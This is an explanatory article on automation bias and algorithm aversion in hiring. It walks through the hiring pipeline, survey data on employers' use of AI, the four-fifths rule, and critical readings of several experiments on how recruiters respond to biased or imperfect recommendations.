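# Automation bias in hiring: how algorithmic recommendations shape human decisions

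## How algorithmic recommendations enter a hiring decision

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, and to make mistakes as a result. Psychologists first studied it in aviation. It matters in hiring because employers use software to score, rank, filter and summarise job applicants, while a person usually still makes the final choice. Each of these outputs is a recommendation because it is meant to inform someone's decision about an applicant. The person who receives it can follow or override it, but often cannot see how the software produced it or which applicants had already been screened out.

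### One application, stage by stage

Employers fill jobs through a hiring pipeline, a sequence of stages that each remove some candidates. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, stress that an applicant can lose out at any stage, from sourcing to final selection. Vendors build and sell hiring tools for every stage. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, put the number of commercial tools at more than 250.

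Suppose a woman with five years' experience in payroll applies for a job as a payroll administrator, and the employer uses a tool wherever it can, though many employers use only one or two. Before she hears of the job, the hiring manager, who will interview the last few candidates and pick one, types a few lines about the role, and a language model drafts an advertisement with a list of requirements. The manager sees the draft as ordinary text and can edit it. If it asks for a particular payroll package that the job doesn't really need, and the manager leaves that requirement in, later tools may score applicants against it.

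The next step is sourcing, in which software searches databases and social media for people who fit the description and produces a list of suggested profiles. The recruiter writes to some of the people on the list but does not see those the search left out. The payroll applicant is not on the list, but she finds the advertisement herself.

An application may open with knockout questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country or holds a certain certificate. The employer often just sets a yes-or-no rule for each question, and a wrong answer ends the application. The recruiter typically sees the applicants who passed, perhaps with a count of those who did not.

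After an applicant passes the initial screening, a program called a parser turns her résumé into a structured record of employers, dates and skills. A ranking model then scores the record against the job description. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite processing speeds of about one résumé a second. The recruiter sees the results on a dashboard. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) describe how such a display can filter out information deemed irrelevant, highlight keywords, and show each applicant's suitability as a place in a ranking or as a diagram. Suppose the parser misreads the applicant's two-column résumé and records two years of experience instead of five. She ranks 40th out of 300, when a correct record would have put her near the top. She still advances because the employer invites the first 50 applicants to the next stage.

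Software may score an applicant's game, personality test or recorded video interview. In newer systems, a language model also conducts the interview. *Beyond the Resumé* (2026) presents one that estimates how well the applicant meets a rubric, a list of the qualities an expert in the job would want to know about, and revises the estimate after each answer. The recruiter gets a transcript and a log of every revision. In simulated interviews with artificial applicants built from a fixed set of profiles, the final estimate matched the right profile 76.1% of the time. Real applicants don't come from a fixed set of profiles, so this is weak evidence about how well the system would judge them.

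The recruiter then draws up a shortlist from the ranking, the interview scores and whatever they had time to read. The hiring manager receives perhaps five names with a summary of each, meets the candidates and chooses among them. The manager may not see any scores, but every earlier tool has influenced who is on the shortlist.

Some products run several of these stages as one. Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov (2025), in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, describe an assistant that reads documents and video, builds a profile of the candidate, checks it against public data and scores technical and cultural fit, with deductions for risk. A person validates the result only after these steps, and has final authority. The developers, who work at technology companies, report that the assistant takes 1.70 hours of work per qualified candidate, compared with 3.33 for an experienced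 recruiter. An arrangement like this, in which a person can review or change a system's output before it takes effect, is called a human in the loop. The term applies whether the recruiter reopens every résumé or approves dozens of results in a row with little review.

### What the person cannot see

A hiring manager who sees "82% match" usually cannot find out what went into the number. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, employers often get high-level summaries from vendors instead of detailed documentation, and cannot inspect the algorithms they use. Sharma and Molamohammadi also cite research on video analysis in which a headscarf or an object in the background changed an applicant's personality score, an effect that nobody could detect from the score alone.

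Applicants screened out before a recruiter sees them are a separate problem, which more careful reading does not solve. A recruiter might judge the 50 people on the dashboard perfectly and never learn that the best candidate was rejected for misunderstanding a knockout question. The ranked list looks complete because it doesn't show where applicants were removed.

Earlier tools also shape the information a person uses to check a recommendation, and this seems the easiest of the three effects to overlook. Suppose a recruiter distrusts the payroll applicant's middling rank and judges her afresh from the profile on the screen. The profile lists two years of experience because the parser misread her résumé, and the ranking rests on the same error. The recruiter agrees with the ranking and mistakes this for a second opinion, but could have found the error only by checking the original résumé.

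Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that a parser may show no bias when tested alone and still contribute to discrimination once an employer connects it to a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. The tools often come from different vendors, which is one reason the effect of a single tool is hard to measure.

### How many employers use these tools

Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary widely, and many come from companies with a commercial interest. The most useful general figures for the United States come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff, surveyed members of its research panel in December 2025. Of those who responded, 39% said their organisation used AI somewhere in human resources, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. AI was used in human resources at 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees, against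 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers handle more applications, so the share of applicants assessed with AI is probably higher than the share of employers who use it. SHRM did not weight the data, and it gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports a far higher number. The company sells a résumé builder, so it has an interest in applicants worrying about software. In March 2026 it surveyed 1,000 US human resources employees involved in hiring and workforce decisions, and 73% said they used AI in hiring decisions. Asked directly, 65% said AI automatically rejects applicants before a person sees them, and 14% said it rejects more than half. If both the 73% and the 65% refer to the whole sample, nearly nine in ten of the employers that use AI let it reject people unseen, which looks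 high. The survey also found that 47% thought AI may have removed candidates they would have advanced, but they were necessarily guessing, because they had no chance to look at those candidates.

The wording of these questions matters, as press coverage of another poll shows. The poll surveyed nearly 1,400 full-time workers, who were not necessarily involved in hiring. HR Dive reported that 35% of companies using AI reject candidates "based on AI recommendations" at any stage, and that 39% do so only at the initial stages. Human Resources Director's *AI could run hiring processes by end of 2026, poll suggests* reported that the remaining 26% never use AI to reject candidates. HR Tech Feed's *Survey* used the same figures to report that three in four companies let AI reject candidates "without human review". But a recruiter who reads an application, sees a low score and rejects the candidate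 has acted on an AI recommendation and still reviewed the application. The poll supports HR Tech Feed's claim only if respondents were asked about human review.

Automated interviews have spread quickly. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports that 52% of employers already use structured AI interviews, based on a poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries by Greenhouse, a vendor of recruiting software. Greenhouse advises employers to have a recruiter review the scores before any candidate advances or is rejected. In Britain, a 2024 survey by CIPD, the professional body for HR, found that 31% of organisations used AI or machine learning in hiring, up from 16% in 2022, according to *Rise of AI in recruitment creating trust gap between employers and jobseekers*, published by the trade outlet Onrec. CIPD's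 *Resourcing and talent planning 2026* (2026) still calls the adoption of many recruitment technologies "fairly limited".

Nearly eight in ten respondents to a 2026 survey by Willo, a screening vendor, said that final hiring decisions must stay human-led, Onrec reported. An employer can hold this view and still let software settle most applications. Greenhouse found that only three in 100 applications reach an interview, and the final decision concerns only the people interviewed.

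### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Automated cockpit aids were supposed to reduce human error, but in the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier suspected that the aids were also creating new kinds. Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach adopt this definition for hiring. It covers both commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which they miss something because the system did not flag it.

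Recruiters can make both commission and omission errors when they use screening software. It would be a commission error, for example, to reject a payroll applicant because the dashboard labels her a weak match when her résumé, open beside it, lists five years of payroll work. An omission error could occur if software that normally flags expired certificates misses one. A recruiter who is used to the warnings might not check the date, as they would have without the software, and so advance an unqualified applicant.

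Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty undergraduates performed a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and other instruments were always right. On six events the aid stayed silent, and people with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for people without it. On six others the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and people followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six.

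The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid was right most of the time, and the gain on those events outweighed the errors it caused. Blind trust is not a good explanation of the errors, because participants relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it. They thought it caught about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

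Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experimental literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and made attention central to their explanation. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do for a recruiter with 300 applications to read in a week. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. That conclusion may be too strong. In an experiment on choosing applicants, Kupfer and colleagues found that people checked more after a warning that the system could make errors, though a reminder of their own responsibility had no such effect.

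The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust algorithmic advice even when it would improve the decision. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach cite work by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people relied less on algorithms after seeing them err. Kupfer and colleagues note that human resources professionals seem to prefer recommendations from colleagues to those from an AI system. They also point to research in which tests, standardised interviews and mechanical scoring clearly beat intuitive judgement in selecting staff. Overriding a recommendation can therefore be an error too. If a recruiter dismisses a sound score because the previous one was wrong, the employer can lose a good candidate.

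### Telling automation bias from reliance

Reliance is the degree to which a recommendation changes a person's choice, for better or worse. It becomes automation bias when it replaces checking and produces errors. To tell the two apart, researchers need to establish what the person would have chosen without the recommendation, and they need some standard for judging which choice was correct.

A high rate of agreement between a recruiter and hiring software doesn't show that the recruiter relied on the software, or that relying on it led to worse decisions. Suppose a recruiter reviews 100 applications and agrees with the software's advance-or-reject label on 90 of them. If the recruiter would have made 88 of those choices anyway, the label had little effect. If the recruiter would have agreed on only 75 when working alone, and the label changed only the other 15 choices, then the recruiter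 did rely on it, but all 15 changes could have corrected mistakes. If the label was right in ten of those cases and wrong in five, the recruiter made five more correct decisions than they would have alone, but also made five commission errors by following wrong labels. A study that reports only the net gain or only the errors is misleading.

Skitka's experiment met both requirements. The group without the aid showed what people do unaided, and the instruments established the correct response to every event. In hiring, an unaided comparison is easier to get than a known right answer. Nobody can judge the same application afresh twice, but researchers can randomly choose who sees the recommendation and who doesn't. This measures the recommendation's average effect but doesn't identify which individual decisions it changed.

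The correct choice is much harder to establish. Researchers can invent applicants and make one of them plainly the best qualified, but this makes the task less realistic. They can also use later job performance, but that is recorded only for people who were hired, so it can't show whether a rejected applicant would have done better. It also helps to record how much people check the recommendation. Kupfer and colleagues found that those who checked more tended to select more suitable applicants. But some people look at the contrary evidence and follow the recommendation anyway, so researchers still need a separate way to judge whether the choice was correct.

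When software rejects an applicant before anyone sees the application, nobody makes a judgement about that applicant that the software could distort. The rejection may be wrong or unfair, but the fault lies in the tool or with whoever chose the cut-off.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Much of the evidence on hiring software concerns whether groups of applicants fare equally well, rather than how the software's recommendations affect human decisions. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 120 men and 75 women apply for a job, and 60 men and 27 women pass screening. The selection rates are 50% for men (60/120) and 36% for women (27/75), so the impact ratio for women is 0.36/0.50 = 0.72.

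The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the US federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, a difference large enough to suggest discrimination. The employer must then show that its procedure is related to the job. In the example, selecting three more women would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.8, so when numbers are small, a handful of decisions can determine whether an employer meets the threshold.

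The rule's official standing is now in doubt. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US job discrimination law, plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the commission had not issued a final rule when the article appeared. The Justice Department has also issued an opinion that the commission's guidelines on unequal outcomes are unconstitutional.

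Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that regulations leave it unclear whether an employer should compare women's and men's selection rates at screening, at interview or at the final offer, and the ratio can differ between these stages. Employers also can't tell from a ratio of 0.72 alone whether the software or the recruiter caused the gap. The software may have ranked the women lower and the recruiter followed its ranking, or the software may have ranked them fairly and the recruiter passed them over.

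## Experiments in which people received biased recommendations

Researchers can separate the software's influence from the recruiter's by writing the recommendations themselves, showing them to people in some tasks but not others, and comparing the choices. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) used this method to study racial bias in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They describe their experiment as the largest so far on how people make decisions alongside racially biased AI.

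### The University of Washington experiment

The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had usable data from 528 participants, who screened applicants for 16 occupations. Eight occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight were poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. Americans tend to associate white people with high-status work, so the researchers used both kinds of occupation to have some recommendations that fitted this stereotype and some that went against it.

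In each task, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview. All the candidates were men. Two were white, and two were from another group, which was Black, Asian or Hispanic depending on the participant. The fifth had a résumé for a different occupation and was clearly unqualified. The résumés signalled race through names and through membership of organisations such as a Black student union or a Mexican American heritage club.

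The comparison depends on the four qualified candidates being equally good. ChatGPT wrote eight work histories for each occupation, 40 other people rated them, and the researchers kept the four with the closest ratings. Each history received only about five ratings, so the match is approximate. The match was poor for home health aides, by the researchers' measure.

The recommendations appeared as green ticks and red crosses beside the candidates and did not come from a real hiring product. Participants did the first task without recommendations, then three more in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. In the neutral task, one white candidate and one from the other group received ticks. In the severely biased task, both candidates from one group received ticks and neither from the other did. To set the moderate level, Wilson and colleagues had three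 language models rank versions of the résumés and counted how many candidates from each group ranked in the top tenth. White candidates did better for most occupations, so the moderate recommendations favoured them about three times in four. Another version favoured the other group equally often.

Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick three of the remaining four, so they chose two from one group and one from the other. The researchers estimated how likely participants were to choose a mostly white set.

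| Recommendations shown | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Neutral | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Without recommendations, participants' choices for high-status jobs were split almost evenly between the two groups. Biased recommendations shifted these choices substantially towards whichever group they favoured, and all four shifts were statistically significant. The pattern for low-status jobs was similar, though the drop from 0.41 to 0.23 was not significant. Under moderate bias, participants' choices for high-status jobs were as skewed as the recommendations, which favoured one group 74% of the time. Under severe bias, the recommendations always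 went to one group, but roughly one participant in ten still chose a majority from the other.

### What the 90% figure measures

This experiment is usually quoted as showing that participants went along with biased AI up to 90% of the time. That figure is the 0.90 in the table, the probability of choosing a mostly white set for a high-status job when both white candidates had ticks and the other two had crosses. It isn't the share of all recommendations that participants followed. When the bias was severe, participants couldn't follow all the recommendations, because they had to pick three candidates and only two had ticks.

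The measure also exaggerates differences, because it classes each set as mostly white or mostly non-white when the two differ by only one candidate. Participants always selected three of the four qualified candidates, so without recommendations each candidate had about a 75% chance of selection, whatever their race. If 90% of participants choose two white candidates and one non-white candidate, and the rest choose one white and two non-white, a white candidate's chance rises to 95% and a non-white candidate's falls to 55%.

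That gives an impact ratio of about 0.58 (0.55/0.95). The ratio for moderate bias is 0.71, so both are below the four-fifths threshold. The ratio could not fall below 0.5 in this experiment because at least one non-white candidate always went through. The 90% figure therefore suggests more obedience than participants had the chance to show, but the effect on candidates was still large. A non-white candidate's risk of rejection rose from about 25% to 45%, while a white candidate's fell from 25% to 5%.

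### Doubting the recommendations, and thinking about race

After the tasks, participants rated the quality of the recommendations and how important they had been to their decisions. Even among those who called the recommendations poor, severe bias against white candidates for high-status jobs cut the probability of choosing a mostly white set by about 45 percentage points.

This result is based on only about 42 people, the 8% of participants who called the recommendations poor. They were spread over two kinds of job and two versions of the bias, so there were around ten in each combination.

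About 15% of participants said the recommendations were not important. Their choices moved by only 4% on average when severe bias fitted the racial stereotype, but by 49% when it went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people found the stereotypical bias easier to spot and resist. They may be right, but the analysis was exploratory and the groups were again small. A safer conclusion is that people's opinion of a recommendation doesn't reliably show whether it influenced them.

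The experiment also included an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily someone links, for example, white faces with words like "capable". Employers sometimes use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Some participants took the test before screening résumés and the others afterwards. Those who took it first made choices that were about 13% less stereotypical. For example, they chose Black candidates more often for high-status jobs.

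The evidence for the 13% figure is weaker than it looks. Task order had a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but none of the differences between individual pairs of conditions was significant. There is also little reason to think the test protected people from biased software. If it had, its effect should have depended on which recommendations people saw, and the analysis found no sign of this (p = 0.62). Participants may just have become more careful about race in general, because sorting people by race probably revealed the study's purpose, which the researchers had hidden. Test scores also did not predict participants' choices.

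### How far the result can be trusted

The most serious objection is that following the recommendations did not lower the quality of participants' choices. Someone with four good résumés, four minutes and no strong preference could reasonably break the tie with a tick that might contain some information. Because no individual choice was wrong, participants could not make commission errors like those in Skitka's flight simulation. The experiment therefore demonstrates strong reliance on the recommendations, but not automation bias in the strict sense.

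The racial skew is still harmful, because an employer that breaks thousands of ties in favor of the same race discriminates even if every person it interviews is qualified. But the experiment can't show whether people would have picked a ticked candidate over a clearly better one, because the unqualified candidate never had a tick.

Participants were also members of an online panel, and the researchers had not selected them for recruiting experience. More than six in ten said they had at least some experience of hiring or managing people, and this experience did not noticeably predict their choices. This is weak evidence that recruiters would choose similarly, since managing a small team is different from screening résumés for a living. Participants received $8.65 whichever candidates they picked and would never work with any of them. A recruiter who has to defend a shortlist to a hiring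 manager has more reason to read carefully, but may also have far more than five résumés to read.

Practice or fatigue probably doesn't explain why later choices differed, although the task without recommendations always came first. Neutral recommendations appeared only in later tasks, and for high-status jobs they produced the same even split as no recommendations. Task order also can't explain the difference between 0.90 and 0.09, which comes from comparing people who saw severe bias in opposite directions at the same stage of the experiment.

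The experiment produced 2,300 trials, of which the researchers analysed 1,526. They dropped 345 because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, which they took as a sign of inattention. But the recommendations could have affected who made this mistake. Someone who clicked on the two ticked names and then added a third at random would sometimes have picked the unqualified candidate, so the exclusions may have removed some of the people who relied on the software most. The exclusions may also have removed careless people who ignored the ticks, and it isn't clear which effect was larger.

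Another 429 trials were excluded because of an error in how often the software recommended candidates in the neutral and moderate conditions during the first wave. The error did not affect the severe condition, which had the most extreme results.

The central finding holds despite these objections. When candidates are close in quality, a simple recommendation can largely determine which of them go forward, and people who show no racial preference of their own will follow recommendations skewed in either direction. An employer therefore can't assume that having a person make the final choice will correct a racial skew in the recommendations. The experiment doesn't establish Wilson and colleagues' broader conclusion that human review, as employers now use it, cannot effectively reduce AI bias. They didn't observe any employer's review process, and their participants never saw a stronger candidate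 whom the recommendations had passed over.

### HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. The 706 who worked in human resources chose whom to hire, and the rest, who worked in banking, chose whom to lend to. These decisions had a measurable right answer.

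The "job" was mental arithmetic. Earlier, 528 members of the public had each spent five minutes adding sets of four small numbers, and they got 61 sums right on average. The HR professionals then hired one person from each of 12 pairs of these people. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education and income, along with an "interview score" from a short questionnaire on motivation and confidence. The more sums an applicant had got right, the more the professional who hired them could earn.

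About a third of the professionals worked without software. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model, which did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model, which used both. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

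The software did not help the HR professionals choose better applicants. Without it, the applicants they chose had averaged 59.1 correct sums, no better than if they had picked at random. With either model, the average was 59.9. If they had always followed the fair model, their hires would have averaged 61.2, compared with 64.8 for the generic model. By not always following the generic model, the average HR professional gave up about five correct sums, worth roughly 80 cents on earnings of about €6.

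Measured by earnings, participants typically overrode the recommendations too often. This is ethically troubling because the recommendations that would have paid best were the discriminatory ones. The size of the advantage may not hold for new applicants. The researchers did not test their models on a separate group of people, and they acknowledge that this may make the models look more reliable than they are.

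Participants relied little on the software throughout. Even when it graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time across hiring and lending combined, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers had expected people to follow the fair model more readily than the generic one, but participants followed both equally. They also rated the two models as equally fair, despite the warning.

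The recommendations still changed who benefited. Without software, participants slightly favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair model showed no gender preference, while those with the generic model leaned towards men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. These results again combine hiring and lending. The bankers showed no gender preference without software, so the original lean towards women came from the HR professionals.

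Participants barely followed the software but still ended up sharing its bias. Their own preferences were probably so weak that a small influence in one direction, over thousands of choices, was enough to reverse them. The evidence for exactly how this happened is weaker. Participants saw a separate grade for each characteristic, and the grades for nationality clearly influenced their choices, but the grades for gender did so only marginally.

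The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, said that overseers are "just as likely to follow advice" from a system whether or not its designers made it fair. This is accurate but could easily be misread as saying that they followed both systems closely. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion and not automation bias. The earnings support this conclusion. But people can ignore most of a system's useful advice and still adopt some of its bias, and an employer whose staff do this gets little benefit from the software while taking on its legal risk.

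Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why professionals might not act as a check on biased recommendations. They saw their role as representing their employer, and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that without feedback they couldn't tell whether their decisions or the software's had been good.

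Several differences between the experiments may explain why these professionals followed recommendations so much less than the American participants. In the American experiment the candidates were equally qualified, so the tick was often the only thing that distinguished them. The European professionals could see differences in age, education and income, and had just stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, which may have encouraged them to stick to those preferences. They also had money at stake. A tool's accuracy can matter too, because it affects how much effort recruiters put into their own judgement. Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so we cannot tell which of them made the difference.

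### Selective adherence

The person using biased software may also be prejudiced. Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc coined the term "selective adherence" for following a recommendation more readily when it agrees with one's own prejudice. According to Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general tendency to defer to an algorithm, but their participants relied more on negative advice when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. If recruiters behave like this, human review would be least effective where applicants most need it, because a prejudiced recruiter would accept the software's unfair rejections and question its fair ones.

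Selective adherence is easy to confuse with ordinary agreement. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own, but this would happen even if the model influenced everyone equally. Suppose a recommendation in favour of a male applicant raises any recruiter's chance of picking him by ten percentage points. A recruiter who would have chosen him 60% of the time now does so 70% of the time, and one who would have chosen him 40% of the time now does so 50% of the time. The recruiter who already preferred men agrees with the software more often, although the recommendation moved both recruiters by the same amount. To demonstrate selective adherence, researchers would have to show that it moved the recruiter who already preferred men further.

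There was no sign of this in the European experiment. Gaudeul and colleagues asked people about their preferences for gender and nationality before showing them any applicants. These preferences affected people's choices by about the same amount whether they had the fair model, the generic model or no software.

The same result bears on a worry the researchers take from a paper by the economist T. A. Khan, that an accurate and fair tool could make a prejudiced person discriminate more. Suppose a woman's work would rate 7 and a man's 6, and a manager will hire the woman only if she is better by at least two points. A perfect tool reports those ratings, so the man gets the job. Without the tool, the manager has to guess, and might rate her 8 and him 5 and hire her. Better information lets the manager apply the prejudice more precisely. The reasoning works in this example, but it implies that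 personal preferences should matter more when people have software, and in this experiment they didn't.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach tested selective adherence directly in a hiring task. Their 260 participants were German speakers, nearly half of them students, and 78.5% had no experience in human resources. They assessed applicants for two jobs, a manager of AI projects and a software developer. For each job, they saw eight male applicants, each with a photo, name, age, brief qualifications and a suitability score from 0 to 100, which participants could change with a slider. Most of the applicants had German names and two had Turkish ones. Each Turkish applicant had a German counterpart with equivalent qualifications. The software gave the two nearly identical scores for half the participants, and scored the Turkish applicant 10% lower for the other half. Participants then said whether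 they were satisfied with a final selection of two applicants, which never included a Turkish applicant in the biased version.

People who saw biased scores changed them slightly more than people who saw unbiased ones. Judging from the published averages, their edits narrowed the gap between each Turkish applicant and his German counterpart by about four points more than the unbiased group's edits did, averaged over the two jobs. The penalty was somewhere under ten points, so they removed roughly half of it. Recruiters on a Danish job portal also offset some of the skew in its recommendations. Sliders may make correction easier than ticks do, because a participant can adjust a score slightly without rejecting the recommendation outright.

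The evidence that prejudice affected these corrections is weak. The researchers measured participants' attitudes towards Turkish people in three ways and compared each measure with the size of their edits for each of the two jobs. Only one of the six correlations was significant. For the manager job, people with warmer feelings towards Turkish people made larger changes (r = –0.156, p = 0.012). This correlation accounts for about 2% of the variation in edits, and with six tests, it could well be due to chance. The usual correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.008.

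The measure also fits the question poorly, because it adds up changes to all eight applicants' scores in either direction. Someone who lowered the Turkish applicants' scores still further would count as relying less on the biased software. The reported p-value also matches the full sample of 260, half of whom saw no bias to adhere to. The experiment seems to leave the question of selective adherence open, although Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach say they found evidence for it.

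The evidence on whether people notice bias at all is firmer. When asked directly at the end, 41% of those who had seen biased scores said the software favoured German applicants. So did 12% of those who had seen unbiased scores, which suggests that some of the 41% were guessing or giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Most of those who saw biased scores missed the pattern, even though it appeared twice, with equally qualified applicants on the same screen.

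Wilson and colleagues cite this study as showing that people rely less on recommendations once they notice bias, and recommend teaching people to notice it. The data support this only in part. Participants who were dissatisfied with the final selection were more likely to report the bias. For the manager job, 52% of dissatisfied participants in the biased group reported it, compared with 23% of satisfied ones. But participants who edited the scores more were no more likely to report it. Some people seem to have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without realising that the errors fell mainly on Turkish applicants. If an employer had asked them whether the software was biased, they would have said no.

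## Recruiters given more and less accurate algorithms

Recruiters who know that a tool is usually right have less reason to check it, so they may miss more of the errors it still makes. This could offset some of the improvement in hiring decisions that an employer would normally expect from a more accurate tool. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this by giving professional recruiters tools of different quality. The hiring experiments described below, including his, all appeared between 2022 and 2024, and none tested today's language models.

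### An experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, hired the recruiters through a freelancing website. All had at least a year's experience, and they charged an average of $40.25 an hour. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter assessed 44 applicants for a software engineering job, one at a time, and decided whether to invite each to an interview. The screen showed a name and a set of buttons that revealed parts of the application, so Dell'Acqua could record clicks as well as time.

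Recruiters had instructions to judge only mathematical ability. Every decision had a right answer because Dell'Acqua had built the applications from the records of real people who took a maths test in PIAAC, the OECD's international survey of adult skills. An invitation was correct if the person had scored above a set threshold.

Some recruiters worked without a tool. Each of the others had a tool whose recommendations were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. The instructions gave the tool's rough accuracy. The two imperfect tools came from an earlier experiment in which about 400 software engineers wrote programs to predict the same maths scores. The 85% tool was the best of these programs, and the 75% tool combined two middling ones. Recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback. The results cover the remaining 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters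 who failed an attention check.

| Tool | How often recruiters followed it | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

(The figures for recruiters with tools add the estimated effect of each tool to the average for recruiters without one.)

The one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% tools could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's headline finding, that the better tool led to worse assessments, depends on a second measure, which scored each decision from 1 (wrong, with extreme confidence) to 10 (correct, with extreme confidence). Recruiters with the 75% tool averaged about 7.4 and those with the 85% tool about 7.2, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further controls).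 Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance, so he did not pick the second after seeing the results. But the two groups made almost the same number of correct decisions, so most of the gap must reflect how confident they felt. The recruiter's confidence matters little to applicants, since the outcome for them is whether they get an interview.

The effect on time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent 50% longer on each application than recruiters with the 85% tool or with no tool. "Falling asleep" is a slightly misleading name for this effect, because recruiters with the better tool worked about as long as those with none, and only the weaker tool changed how long they took. The number of clicks hardly differed between groups, so recruiters with the weaker tool did not use the extra time to open more of each application.

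Some accounts of the experiment make claims that the data don't support. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with none. They did about two points better, although that difference was not significant either. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and says that recruiters with the weaker tool learned its weaknesses and improved. Dell'Acqua's abstract also says they improved. But their advantage over recruiters with no tool was 3.3 percentage points in the first half of the main task and 3.1 in the second, so there is little sign that they learned anything the others didn't.

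### Too little checking, or too many overrides?

Collins points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate tool would have matched its accuracy if they had always followed its recommendations. They were right about 74% of the time, so they must have overridden correct recommendations more often than wrong ones.

Judging from how often they followed the tool, the recruiters overrode roughly eight of its 15 errors in every 100 applications, but also about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. By this estimate, around 18 of their 26 mistakes came from rejecting good advice and only seven or eight from accepting bad advice. This looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias.

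By the same calculation, recruiters given the 75% tool would have had to override about 24 of its 25 errors and 23 of its 75 correct recommendations. People who get 72% of decisions right on their own are unlikely to spot nearly every error, so the published 53% may not measure simple agreement with that tool. These recruiters spent an extra ten seconds on each application and ended up about as accurate as the tool alone.

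Collins concludes that employers should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. That seems right for Dell'Acqua's task, where recruiters judged a single ability and probably had little information that the software lacked. The conclusion is less convincing when recruiters have better information than the software, such as an original résumé that the parser misread.

Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the weaker tool mainly to experienced recruiters. Among the 72% who said they had considerable experience, the 75%-accurate tool raised accuracy by 3.1 points and the 85%-accurate tool by 1.0. Among the rest, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. The less experienced recruiters also gained more from the tool that was always right (16.8 points against 10.9), presumably because they overrode it less. The pattern is plausible, but the margins of error for the two imperfect tools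 are about as large as the differences between them.

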